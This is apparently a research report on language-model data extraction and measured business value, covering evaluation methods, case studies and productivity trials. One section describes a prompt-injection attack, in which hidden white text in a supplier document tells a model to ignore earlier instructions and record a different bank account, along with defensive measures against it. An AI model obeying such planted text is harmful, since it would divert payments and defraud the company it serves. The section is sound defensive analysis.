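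Each field should have its own accuracy score, because an average can hide an improvement in one field. *Evaluate and Improve Structured Extraction*, a tutorial from the monitoring software vendor Langfuse, uses 30 synthetic insurance claims. In it, a new instruction not to invent information can lead the model to replace policyholders' names with a placeholder, even when the claim states them. In the run shown, a further instruction restored the names, but average field accuracy fell from 95% to 93%, so anyone looking only at the average would have rejected the fix. Langfuse also advises setting aside some documents that nobody inspects while adjusting the prompts, because repeated adjustments gradually fit the prompts to the quirks of the test set.

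Test sets become outdated as new suppliers and layouts change the incoming documents, which is known as drift. A company can watch for drift by tracking how often each field is null, fails a check or is corrected by a reviewer, separately for each type of document. If the deposit field suddenly starts coming back null in leases from one landlord, the model has probably stopped finding the clause. Correction rates are not enough on their own because they don't include errors that reviewers overlook.

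Even if the correction rate were a constant 12%, most batches of 100 values would have between 6 and 18 corrections by chance. In the lease system, the rate for base rent varied between 0% and 30% from one batch to the next, which is too much for chance alone. Similar documents probably arrived together, so comparing each landlord's leases with that landlord's earlier ones would be more informative than watching the overall rate.

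### Documents that carry hostile instructions

The checks described so far are meant to catch accidental errors. A document can also contain text meant to manipulate the model, an attack called prompt injection. For example, a supplier might add a line in white letters on a white background that tells the model to ignore earlier instructions and record a different bank account. The model receives the company's instructions and the supplier's document as one sequence of tokens, so it may follow the instructions in the document instead of the company's.

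Telling the model to ignore such text helps but is not reliable, so the system should limit what the model can do when that fails. Handschuh and colleagues treat all model output as data, and their software never runs it as code without checking it first. A model that extracts lease terms doesn't need to send email, open web pages or write to the database. It can return a record, and a separate program can decide what to store. Many of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed relied on such restrictions, including read-only access, although they generally gave security a lower priority than output quality.

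These limits don't stop a false value from entering the record. A fraudulent account number fits the schema, and a search for the supporting quotation will succeed because the hostile sentence is in the document. The defence has to come from outside the document. Code can compare the account number with the one on file and hold any change until an employee confirms it by calling a number the company already had. Code can also check for hidden white text by comparing the text stored in the PDF with the text scanning software reads from the page, which usually doesn't include white letters.

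## Where has automated extraction worked in practice, and how does it compare with people?

Automated extraction has worked best where people still check the output. Models have come within about three percentage points of trained readers when extracting a few facts about cancer patients. A UK government tool roughly halves the time councils need to turn old planning documents into data. Results were much worse where a field was loosely defined or a document contained more than a thousand values.

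### Testing against fallible people

If a property company judges new software by comparing its output with the values its staff typed in last year, it assumes that the staff were always right. Aaron Cohen of the cancer-data company Flatiron Health warns that such a test cannot reveal cases where the model was right and the person was wrong (Borfitz, *More Personalized Medicine Possible Using Large Language Models*, 2025).

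Staff errors can make a model look less accurate than it is when its output is checked against their work. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* compares a model's output with values that staff had entered during routine work in radiation oncology. The two matched 83.8% of the time on the test data. When the researchers reviewed the notes, they found that about 7.5% of the routine values were wrong, close to the 6.6% that Garza and colleagues calculated for people extracting data from medical records. Some of the mismatches were therefore probably caused by staff errors.

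A fairer test scores both the model and a trained person against a second person's independent reading. Suppose the model and both people each get 95% of values right, and no two of them ever make the same mistake. The model will match the second person on 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of values, so it appears to make twice as many errors as it really does. But the first person will also match the second on about 90%, so the comparison correctly shows that the model and the first person are equally accurate. If the model's true accuracy is m, the first person's is h and the second person's is r, the measured gap is

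mr − hr = (m − h) × r

With r at 95%, a true gap of 2 points appears as 1.9.

The assumption about mistakes can fail if two people who learned from the same manual misread a field in the same way. Their agreement would then make the first person look better than the model.

### Flatiron's cancer records

Flatiron Health, an affiliate of the drug company Roche, turns cancer clinics' records into research data and sells it to drug companies. Its human baseline is unusually well documented. *Real-world study of overall survival with palbociclib plus aromatase inhibitor* describes about 1,500 abstractors, including oncology nurses, who extracted data from patients' records. As a quality check, two abstractors sometimes read the same record, and a review panel settled any disagreements.

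The company has since moved much of this work to language models. Flatiron Health's *Ensuring reliability of curated EHR-derived data* (2026) summarises its method for testing them, called VALID (Validation of Accuracy for LLM/ML-Extracted Information and Data). It has three parts:

1. Measure accuracy separately for each variable, such as the date of diagnosis, and compare it with that of expert abstractors.
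2. Run automatic checks for contradictory or implausible data, such as a treatment that patients at that stage rarely receive.
3. Repeat a known analysis, such as how long patients survive on a drug, and see whether the extracted data gives the same result.

The second and third parts can expose faults that a small test set misses. In the preprint version of their paper, Estevez, Singh and colleagues (2025) also recommend comparing accuracy between demographic groups. Flatiron did this for breast cancer diagnoses and found that the model missed more cases among patients aged 75 and over. Cohen suggested to Borfitz that some older patients spend the winter in another state and see a different doctor there, which leaves gaps in their records that no prompt can fill.

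In July 2025 Flatiron presented a study that used a Claude model to identify cancer progression, meaning growth or spread, across 14 types of cancer. The study counted progression only if the treating clinician had confirmed it. Flatiron Health (2025) reported that the model's F1 scores were "similar" to those of expert abstractors, and that estimates of how long patients lived without progression were nearly identical. The company's other summary, *Using large language models for scalable extraction of real-world progression events* (2025), reports only that the model "approached" human performance. Neither summary gives the F1 scores or the number of patients.

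The model did worst on endometrial cancer, melanoma and liver cancer. According to Cohen, it had trouble distinguishing tests done to diagnose advanced disease from early signs that the disease had progressed. Abstractors tend to struggle with the same cases, because the difference may not be clear from the chart.

Flatiron published more detail on prostate cancer in 2026. *Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model (LLM)-Derived Prostate Cancer...* (Ward, Qian and colleagues) covers the US, and *Extending the Validation of Accuracy...* (Lhoste, Sujenthiran and colleagues) covers the UK.

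| | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the dataset | 373,524 | 13,901 |
| Patients in the test sets, each read by two people | 349–500 | 587 |
| Model's F1 below abstractors', first diagnosis | 2.10 points | Within 2.6 points |
| Model's F1 below abstractors', spread to other organs | 2.11 points | Within 2.3 points |
| Model's F1 below abstractors', response to hormone treatment | 0.52 points | Not reported |

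The first two variables include the date, and in the UK a date counted as correct if it was within 30 days. That tolerance is reasonable for survival research but would be far too loose for the end date of a lease.

Neither study reports the F1 scores themselves, so these gaps are hard to interpret. A fall from 98% to 96% would double the shortfall from a perfect score, while a fall from 80% to 78% would increase it by a tenth. The samples are also small for measuring differences of this size. With 500 patients and an accuracy of 90%, the margin of error is about 2.6 points either way.

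The replication results are reassuring for drug researchers. Among US patients at an advanced stage who were taking a common type of hormone-blocking drug, median survival was 25.3 months in the model's data and 24.4 months in the abstractors' data. *High-quality, validated AI-enabled research* (Hankinson, 2026), an article aimed partly at drug companies, calls such results "clinically interchangeable". But a median can be right even if many individual dates are wrong, as long as the errors roughly cancel out. A correct average isn't enough for a landlord, who needs the correct rent for each lease.

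The UK comparison is stronger because it includes national registry data, which Flatiron doesn't produce. One-year survival for patients with the most advanced stage was 85.4% in Flatiron's data and 84.3% in the registry. The share of patients whose cancer had already spread at diagnosis in 2021 was 18.6% in Flatiron's data and 16.4% in the registry. The gap may not be due to extraction errors, because the patients in the two sources may differ.

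Even a perfect reading of doctors' notes would have missed some events counted as prostate cancer progression. In *Customization of a Large Language Model Approach to Capture PSA and Imaging...*, Magee, Ward and colleagues added progression events based on blood tests for PSA, a protein that often rises as prostate cancer grows. Depending on the stage of treatment, 20% to 36% of patients had at least one event that appeared only in these tests. Whether such a rise should count as progression depends on how progression is defined.

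### People and a model at Mount Sinai

Hospital researchers with no data to sell have found a wider range of results. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026) had four clinicians at Mount Sinai in New York review the records of 20 patients each. Patients in the study had a median of 279 notes. Each clinician searched ten patients' records in the usual way. For the other ten, the clinician corrected the output of MedGemma, an open medical model from Google, in an interface that highlighted the text behind each value.

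The model's help raised the clinicians' accuracy from 68% to 89% and cut their median time per patient from 9.4 minutes to 3.6. The gains were largest for facts scattered across several notes, where a person working alone has to search the most. The clinicians were two residents, a fellow and a medical student, so professional abstractors might have gained less.

The model alone scored 69.3%, but this can't be compared directly with the clinicians' scores, with or without the model, because the figures cover different sets of variables. The 69.3% is an average over twelve variables, including three that the researchers counted as zero because the model found no correct values for them. The model averaged 92% on the other nine. The comparison of clinicians excluded variables that were too rare in the sample. The study shows that the model helped the clinicians, but not how much their checking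 improved on the model's output.

The reference answers were imperfect too. Independent raters agreed on only 70% of values. Where they agreed, the reference answer matched theirs 81% of the time, so in the other 19% either the reference or both raters were wrong. The researchers scored both methods against the same reference, which makes the 21-point improvement more trustworthy than either accuracy figure, although its 95% confidence interval runs from 10 to 32 points.

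Human accuracy also depends heavily on the documents. In *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models*, a person extracting 14 facts from each of 40 synthetic letters got 98% right, and a model got more than 99%. A supplier that claims "human-level accuracy" should therefore be able to say which people, documents and fields it means.

### Uber's invoices

Uber receives invoices from thousands of suppliers in more than 25 languages. Each invoice has 15 to 20 fields and a list of items. In an April 2025 post on its engineering blog, Uber describes a system in which scanning software reads the page, OpenAI's GPT-4 extracts the values, and ordinary code applies the company's rules. An employee then compares the values with the PDF side by side and corrects any errors before the invoice goes on for approval and payment.

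Uber reports 90% overall accuracy in extracting data from invoices, a 70% reduction in average handling time and a cost saving of 25% to 30%. It measured accuracy by comparing the extracted fields with the values it already had on file for past invoices. Invoice numbers had to match exactly, while descriptions could match approximately. A typing mistake in the old data would count as an error by the model.

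Although accuracy was 90% overall, employees still had something to correct on most invoices. Uber says that 35% of invoices reached 99.5% accuracy and that 65% exceeded 80%, but doesn't make clear whether the second group includes the first. If the groups are separate, the 65% must have averaged about 85% to give 90% overall, which means two to three wrong fields on an invoice with 15 to 20. If the second group includes the first, about a third of invoices were no more than 80% accurate.

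Uber measured the cost saving against its manual process. Many invoices already went through older rule-based automation, so the saving over Uber's previous mix of methods may have been smaller. The post doesn't explain why costs fell much less than handling time, but handling may have been only part of the cost. If it made up 40% of the total, a 70% cut in handling time would save 28% before the cost of the new software.

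Uber chose GPT-4 over Flan-T5, a smaller open model trained on a year of Uber's invoices. Flan-T5 was slightly more accurate on the main invoice fields, at over 90%, but its accuracy dropped sharply from the second item in each list onward, and the training led it to invent items. GPT-4 was better at reporting what was on the page, so Uber used it for that and put the company's rules in code.

These results come from a model that is now obsolete. The company planned to remove human review only for types of invoice with a record of 100% accuracy. Uber Freight's *From paper to payment* advertises a 50% cut in billing disputes, but that is a sales claim about a different system.

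### Two hours, two minutes and the time in between

England's councils hold many planning records only as scans and old maps. A government tool called Extract turns three kinds of these into digital records: conservation areas, tree preservation orders and Article 4 directions, which withdraw some rights to build without planning permission. The housing ministry's digital team announced in June 2026 that 50 planning authorities were using Extract and had processed more than 1,000 documents (MHCLG Digital, *Extract is here*, 2026).

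The announcement compares up to two hours of manual work with two minutes for Extract, a reduction of 98%. An earlier report in The Construction Index, based on trials at three councils, gave one to two hours for manual work and three minutes for Extract. Both comparisons leave out the time planning officers spend checking and correcting the result.

The government's AI team, i.AI, which built Extract with the ministry, included that time in its *Extract evaluation* and estimated an overall saving of 40% to 55%. The team ran the tool on 413 documents for which councils had already made digital records, and estimated how often each kind of output would need no more than minor edits.

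| Output | Requirement for a good draft | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation area | At least 80% overlap with the human-drawn boundary | 81–89% |
| Article 4 area | At least 80% overlap with the human-drawn boundary | 40–58% |
| Building rights affected by an Article 4 direction | At least 80% correct | 69–88% |
| Trees and zones in a preservation order | All listed | 90–97% |
| Their positions on the map | At least 80% close to the right place | 58–72% |

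Reading the list of trees was much easier than placing them on a map. Extract positions an old map by looking for named landmarks and then matching the shapes of roads and buildings to a modern map. This often fails in rural areas or where the street layout has changed. Article 4 directions did worst because the documents are often old and many cover open land.

i.AI expected about two thirds of all drafts to need only minor edits, and estimated that those would save 60% to 80% of the time. At the midpoints of its ranges, these good drafts save about 46% of the time across all documents, out of a total saving of about 47.5%. If both kinds of document take equally long by hand, each poor draft saves only roughly 5%. This rough calculation suggests that correcting a badly placed map takes almost as long as starting again. Improving the poor drafts would save much more time than speeding up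 processing.

Running Extract again sometimes helped. Over three runs, it produced at least one good draft for three quarters of the documents, but a council would still need an officer to identify the good drafts.

The evaluators had trouble checking the text and dates that Extract produced because the human records were incomplete. On the national planning data platform, 26% of records had no start date and 16% had no name. Extract filled in more of the dates, but the evaluators could not score those that no person had recorded. They concluded that Extract was good at transcribing text, including handwriting, but unsuitable for use without human review.

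### Where longer tables defeated the model

Researchers who review medical evidence copy results from many clinical trials into one large table. Murton, Boulton and colleagues (2025) at Costello Medical, a consultancy, tested GPT-4o on this work in *Harnessing Large‐Language Models for Efficient Data Extraction in Systematic Reviews*. The accompanying table shows their results for five endometrial cancer studies that they had not used to develop the main prompts.

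| Data | Values to extract | GPT-4o F1 | Human F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study characteristics | 180 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Patient characteristics | 2,130 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Main results on effectiveness | 1,342 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| All results on effectiveness | 8,800 | 0.30 | 0.92 |

The last two rows use the same 153 fields, but the last row includes every subgroup, time point and type of analysis, which raises the average from 268 values per study to 1,760. When the researchers first tried to include subgroups while developing the prompts, GPT-4o retrieved very few. Separate follow-up prompts for subgroups and other time points made it return more, but it also invented some. On studies of a heart condition, GPT-4o scored 0.22 for all effectiveness results, compared with 1.0 for people.

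The human scores may be too high because the reference was one person's extraction checked by a second person, whereas Flatiron used a separate reading. GPT-4o is also an old model, and coding agents now handle long tables far better. The results still suggest that a team could safely start by automating the extraction of study and patient characteristics, and leave the full results tables to people until it has tested a newer system.

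### What the successes share

The systems at Flatiron, Mount Sinai, Uber and the English councils all extract a limited set of facts. People had done the same work before, so the developers could compare the systems' output with theirs. None of the work needs an answer within seconds. Checking is also relatively easy, at least at Uber, Mount Sinai and the councils, because the reviewer sees each value next to its source and can quickly spot, for example, a boundary drawn on the wrong side of a river.

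This list comes mostly from organisations that chose to publish good results, so it can't show that these features caused the success. A project that had most of them and still did badly is more useful to look at. *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Data Extraction from Unstructured Patient Records* (Klusty, Solie and colleagues, 2025) describes one at the University of Kentucky. The system had to find only five conditions and their dates in the records of 100 patients. Experts had already read every record, and there was no hurry.

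| Condition | Patients who had it, according to the experts | Patients flagged by the model | Correctly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traumatic spinal cord injury | 61 | 63 | 53 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 19 | 18 | 15 |
| Heart attack | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| Stroke | 6 | 14 | 3 |
| Minor stroke (TIA) | 2 | 5 | 2 |

For stroke, the system's F1 was only 0.30, although its accuracy was 86%. A program that always answered "no stroke" would have been 94% accurate. The system did worse on dates, even though only the year had to match. None of the 14 years it gave for a diabetes diagnosis matched the experts' answers.

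Part of the problem was that strokes were rare. The model wrongly flagged 12% of patients who had not had a stroke, compared with 26% of those without a spinal injury. But only six patients had had a stroke and 94 had not, so false alarms outnumbered real cases. A company searching 400 leases for an unusual clause would face the same problem.

An expert could quickly review the 14 flagged records and correct any that were flagged wrongly, but finding the three missed strokes would mean reading the other 86. The original manual review of all 100 records took about 55 hours, including a second reading of ten.

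Klusty and colleagues attribute many of the errors to incomplete definitions, such as not specifying how severe a spinal injury had to be to count. Results improved when they made the criteria stricter, though they give no figures. Some notes gave only approximate dates, such as "about a decade ago" for an injury. In a few cases the experts rechecked a record and found the model had been right. The scores therefore understate how well the model read the notes, but a researcher who needed a list of stroke patients still couldn't have used its output as it stood.

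The Kentucky results suggest two more conditions: the document has to state the answer, and people have to agree on what counts as an answer. Even specialists find the second difficult. In *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?*, Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues (2026) worked with seven cancer research teams on 14 extraction tasks over eight months. Twelve of the tasks needed significant revision. The clinicians knew which notes to trust when two of them conflicted, but found it hard to put that judgement into a prompt.

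The trial reviews also show that a short list of fields is not enough if each field can have hundreds of values. A human baseline is also little use if nobody compares the system with it, as happened with the lease system that replaced 30 temporary workers. The choice of measure matters too. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) describes an insurance prototype, tested on synthetic data, whose completeness score is the share of fields filled in, so a system could get a perfect score by inventing a value for every blank.

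Before buying any software, a company can measure how often its own employees agree. Two of them could fill in the same fields from the same 50 leases without seeing each other's answers. Fields on which they often disagree need a clearer definition, and their rate of agreement on the rest is a realistic standard for judging a model.

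## Which other business uses have delivered measured value?

Apart from data extraction, the best evidence of gains from language models is in customer support and software development. Trials have also found large time savings in drafting and other office work, but few companies have yet seen AI raise their overall productivity.

### How much weight the evidence can bear

A randomised trial gives the most reliable results because chance decides who gets the tool, so the groups with and without it should otherwise be alike. The next most reliable method is a staggered rollout, in which the company introduces the tool to different people in different months and researchers compare those who have it with colleagues who are still waiting. This comparison can mislead if the company starts with its most enthusiastic teams or lets staff choose when to begin.

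A company's own before-and-after figures are weaker evidence, though they are more useful when the company says what it is comparing. For example, Airbnb reports that an AI assistant has cut its support costs per booking by 16% (PYMNTS, *Monday.com and Airbnb Are Putting Numbers Behind AI's ROI*, 2026). Using the cost per booking accounts for growth in bookings, but that cost could also have fallen because fewer trips went wrong or because Airbnb paid less for staff. Surveys cover many more companies, but they record what people believe the effect was.

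Suppliers' claims deserve the least weight. AIUseCaseHub's *The state of enterprise AI* (2026) draws on a catalogue of 3,980 public accounts of AI deployments, only 37% of which give a number for the result. Of 1,107 claims stated as percentages, 69.7% were multiples of five and 49.8% were multiples of ten, compared with about 20% and 10% expected without such rounding. This suggests that many of the figures are estimates rather than measurements. The median claim was a 40% improvement, which is larger than most effects researchers have found in workplaces.

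### Customer support

In the best-known study of AI in customer support, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,179 agents at a software company as it gradually gave them an AI assistant. The assistant, which suggested replies, is now several generations old. According to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), agents with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour. New and less skilled agents gained the most, while *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) reports no significant help for the most skilled or experienced. One explanation is that the assistant passed on the habits of the company's better agents, who had little to learn from it.

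Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, tested a similar tool in a randomised trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where two of the six researchers work. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave the assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 agents who dealt with refunds, exchanges and similar problems. All of them had been in the job for less than a year. The assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, which the agent could send, edit or ignore.

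| Outcome | Typical level | Effect of access to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 36 seconds | 7.9% shorter |
| Length of the chat | 466 seconds | 1.1% shorter |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.46 | 0.042 points higher |
| Rated chats that scored 1 or 2 | 35% | 1.2 percentage points lower |
| Customers back with the same problem within three days | 38% | No significant change |

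A 1.1% cut in chat length is about five seconds. Agents typically handled two or three chats at once, so the saving in their time was probably smaller. The effect was small partly because agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using a suggestion shortened a chat by 4.1%, so the benefit might grow if agents used the tool more.

On average, customers gave slightly better ratings but were just as likely to come back with the same problem. If Alibaba had tracked only speed and ratings, it could have concluded that the assistant was solving more problems. But among the fifth of agents who had the best ratings before the trial, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose. When these agents used the assistant, they spent more time away from each chat handling other chats, which may have interrupted a routine that already worked. A company could avoid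 some of this decline by offering the tool first to new or struggling agents.

The 14% and the 1.1% are not directly comparable because the two studies measured different things. The agents' work also differed, since those at the software company handled long technical queries, where a good suggestion can save a lot of searching, while Alibaba's followed fairly standard procedures in short chats. In both cases an employee decided what to send, so the results can't show what happens when software answers customers by itself, the use that would save the most in wages.

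### Software development

Studies of coding tools often count pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. A change becomes part of the program when someone merges it, usually after a colleague has reviewed it.

Workplace experiments with AI coding assistants have had mixed results. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that Cui and colleagues ran three field experiments with 4,867 developers and found a 26% increase in completed tasks. Less experienced developers gained more. Other workplace experiments have found no significant change in the number of merged pull requests. These results are lower than the most quoted figure for several years, which was that developers finished 55% faster with GitHub Copilot. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), that figure came from a single exercise in which GitHub's own researchers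 had 95 developers build a small web server.

One trial found that software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had 16 experienced developers work on their own open-source projects and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. These developers already knew their code well, so they had less to gain from AI suggestions and could lose time checking them. The table compares these results with later ones.

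| Developers | Period | Comparison | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,867 at three organisations | 2022–2023 | Random access to the tool | 26% more completed tasks |
| 16 experienced open-source developers | February–June 2025 | Random, by task | Tasks took 19% longer (95% interval: 2% to 39% longer) |
| 10 of the same developers | From August 2025 | Random, by task | Tasks took 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
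| 47 newly recruited developers | From August 2025 | Random, by task | Tasks took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |
| 802 at one software company | January 2024–April 2026 | The same developers before and after they started using AI | 12% more pull requests at first, rising to about 50% more |
| Microsoft engineers | January–April 2026 | Early users against a forecast based on non-users | 24% more merged pull requests (14.5% to 33.7% more) |

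The late-2025 estimates point to a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. METR (2026) considers them unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The experiment therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and the true speed-up was probably larger. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) states that recent models cause "material acceleration". That judgement is reasonable but relies more on the likely direction of the bias than on the measured times.

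The two studies from 2026 have much larger samples but no random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. Output barely changed when he set the target. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with further use, and the company came close to the target in the tenth month.

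Part of that doubling had other causes. After He and colleagues allowed for changes that affected all developers in a given month, AI use accounted for an increase of about 50%. Even this may be too high, because developers chose how much to use AI, and those with more code to write would probably both use it more and submit more pull requests. The added pull requests were larger than before, so the gain does not seem to come from splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. It was concentrated in newer code, with little change in the company's oldest programs.

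At Microsoft, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied coding tools that can carry out a whole task instead of suggesting the next few lines. They looked at engineers who were using these tools in the first full week of January 2026, and used the output of colleagues who never used them to forecast how many pull requests those engineers would have merged without the tools. Over the next four months, the engineers merged 24% more than forecast, with no clear sign that the gain was fading. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened three months earlier, they found no effect, which makes it less likely that the early users were simply improving faster than everyone else.

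The Microsoft engineers already had older AI tools, so the 24% measures only what the new ones added. The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, the maker of one of the two products they tested. GitHub's product came out well ahead of its competitor, Anthropic's Claude Code, but the tools weren't assigned at random, so the ranking is weak evidence about which is better.

Together, these results suggest that the slowdown of early 2025 is no longer typical of professional work. It is less clear how much of the change comes from better models. He and colleagues found no clear jump in AI users' gains after any of three major model releases between September 2025 and February 2026, although developers may have taken time to switch to the new models. Practice with the tools also seems to matter.

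The number of pull requests is also only a rough measure of value. A pull request can add a feature that nobody uses, and someone has to review it. At the company with the doubling target, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Automated reviews soon covered more pull requests than human reviews did. The company reversed or repaired merged code no more often than before, but poorly understood code might take longer than a few months to cause trouble.

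The tools can also be expensive. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a report that one employee at Meta used 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which would have cost more than $1.4 million at the public price of $5 per million. Most developers use far fewer tokens, but a company that counts pull requests should also track its spending on the tools.

### Drafting, search and office assistants

In a 2023 trial by Noy and Zhang, 453 professionals wrote short business documents such as press releases and emails. Those who had ChatGPT finished in about 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. Weaker writers gained the most. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) describes a later trial of legal work in which two AI tools, one of which searched legal sources before answering, improved speed and quality on most tasks.

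Gains on one task don't guarantee gains on another that looks similar. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who had it worked about 25% faster and produced better work. The researchers also designed a business problem that the model was likely to get wrong, because the answer required comparing figures with remarks in interviews. Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to solve that problem correctly. The models in all these trials are obsolete, and newer ones would probably handle that problem, but a confident wrong answer on a harder one could still mislead people in the same way.

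Time savings look smaller across a whole working week. A 2024 study of eleven occupations in Denmark found that AI chatbot users reported saving 2.8% of their working hours, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or employment in Denmark as of 2024.

Official UK evaluations of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, also found reported time savings without showing that staff got more work done. In late 2024 the government gave Copilot to 20,000 civil servants, who reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation by the Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time savings had made staff more productive. People also judge their own savings poorly. METR warns that developers' reports of large speed-ups can be quite unreliable, even though developers can see exactly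 what they have produced.

Much of the difference between the time AI saves in a trial and over a working week comes from how little of the week the task takes up and how long the output takes to check. If drafting takes up 10% of an employee's time and AI cuts that time by 40%, the employee saves 4% of the week. If checking the drafts takes half of the time saved, 2% is left, and the company benefits only if the employee does something useful with it.

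### Did 95% of company pilots fail?

In 2025 NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab, published *The GenAI Divide*, which became famous for claiming that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots had brought no measurable return. Technology shares fell sharply the week the claim spread, although investors also had other worries. Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, says the research consisted of interviews with 150 executives, a survey of 350 employees and a review of 300 AI projects. NANDA says it consisted of interviews at 52 organisations, survey responses from 153 senior leaders at industry conferences, and a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed projects. On either account, the sample of pilots was not random.

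The figure is also easy to misread. NANDA found that 60% of organisations had evaluated a custom or task-specific tool, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into production. By that count, a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot went on to use the tool, and most of the 95% with no such tool in production had never run a pilot. By comparison, about 40% of organisations had put a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT to use.

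The definition of success was also demanding. The trade publication BigDATAwire objects that NANDA counted a pilot as a failure unless it brought sustained profit gains, even if it had created other benefits. A tool that saved every employee half an hour a week would count as a failure unless someone could trace the saving to the company's accounts. The report also found that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for tools that companies built themselves. Both rates are far above 5%, so they must describe a different group of projects or a different kind of success.

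NANDA may also have had a stake in the result. It develops technical standards for networks of AI agents, and Kahn points out that it could benefit if companies concluded that existing tools didn't work. He found no sign that NANDA had skewed the data. He read the report as blaming the way companies used the tools more than the tools themselves.

Better data from 2026 support the more modest claim that most companies have not yet noticed an effect on productivity. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks helped recruit a representative sample. Of the firms surveyed, 69% used AI, but 89% of executives said it had not affected sales per employee over the previous three years. If the 89% includes firms that don't use AI,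 at most about one in six firms using AI had seen an effect.

That is weak evidence that the tools are useless. Finishing a report sooner doesn't by itself raise sales per employee, and many firms had barely started using AI. The executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, much more than the effect they had seen but far less than most suppliers claim.

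Studies that compare companies with and without AI tend to look more favourable. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found that labour productivity in Europe was higher where more firms had adopted AI, especially for image recognition and process automation. The study comes from Eurochambres, an association of chambers of commerce that promotes adoption. Higher productivity could also lead firms to adopt AI, because Yotzov and colleagues found that productive firms are more likely to adopt it.

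The same problem affects a JPMorganChase Institute analysis of 124,000 small businesses. *Small businesses that use AI regularly made about $47,000 more* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that regular users had about $47,000 more revenue in their first year, but that firms at least eight years old gained nothing. Young firms that are already growing may be more willing to pay for AI. They may also find it easier to build their work around the tool. Kahn suggests this is one reason start-ups in NANDA's research were more likely to see a return, since they often have fewer entrenched processes.

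Large firms are increasing their AI budgets despite a payback period of five to six years, according to PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Enterprise AI Payback Curve* (2026). The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, even though its effects aren't yet clear in aggregate data. As with the other company accounts, executives choose which successes to mention.

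### Withdrawn cuts, false answers and invented references

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 call-centre jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff's union said that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised and withdrew the cuts, admitting that its assessment of the roles had been wrong.

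The case shows that the bank misjudged how many people it needed, but it doesn't show how often the bot gave wrong answers. The original figure of 2,000 calls came from a before-and-after comparison without a control group, so a change in demand could easily have hidden or exaggerated the bot's effect. Introducing the bot for a random share of callers would have given the bank a much better estimate before it announced any cuts.

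Air Canada's chatbot error probably wasn't a language model's hallucination, though it is often cited as one. In November 2022 a customer, Jake Moffatt, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could claim the discount after buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled this out. In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

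The tribunal noted that Air Canada had given no information about the nature of its chatbot. The conversation took place before ChatGPT was released at the end of that month, so the chatbot probably gave a scripted answer that was wrong or out of date. The legal reasoning still applies to language models. Air Canada suggested that it could not be liable for what a chatbot told a customer, but the tribunal held that a company is responsible for everything on its website. The tribunal also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

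Consultancies have made errors that clearly involved a language model. In 2025 Deloitte delivered a review of welfare compliance to the Australian government for about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited publications that didn't exist. The review also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. It maintained that the findings and recommendations were unaffected. A month later, journalists found false citations in a Deloitte report on health staffing for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador.

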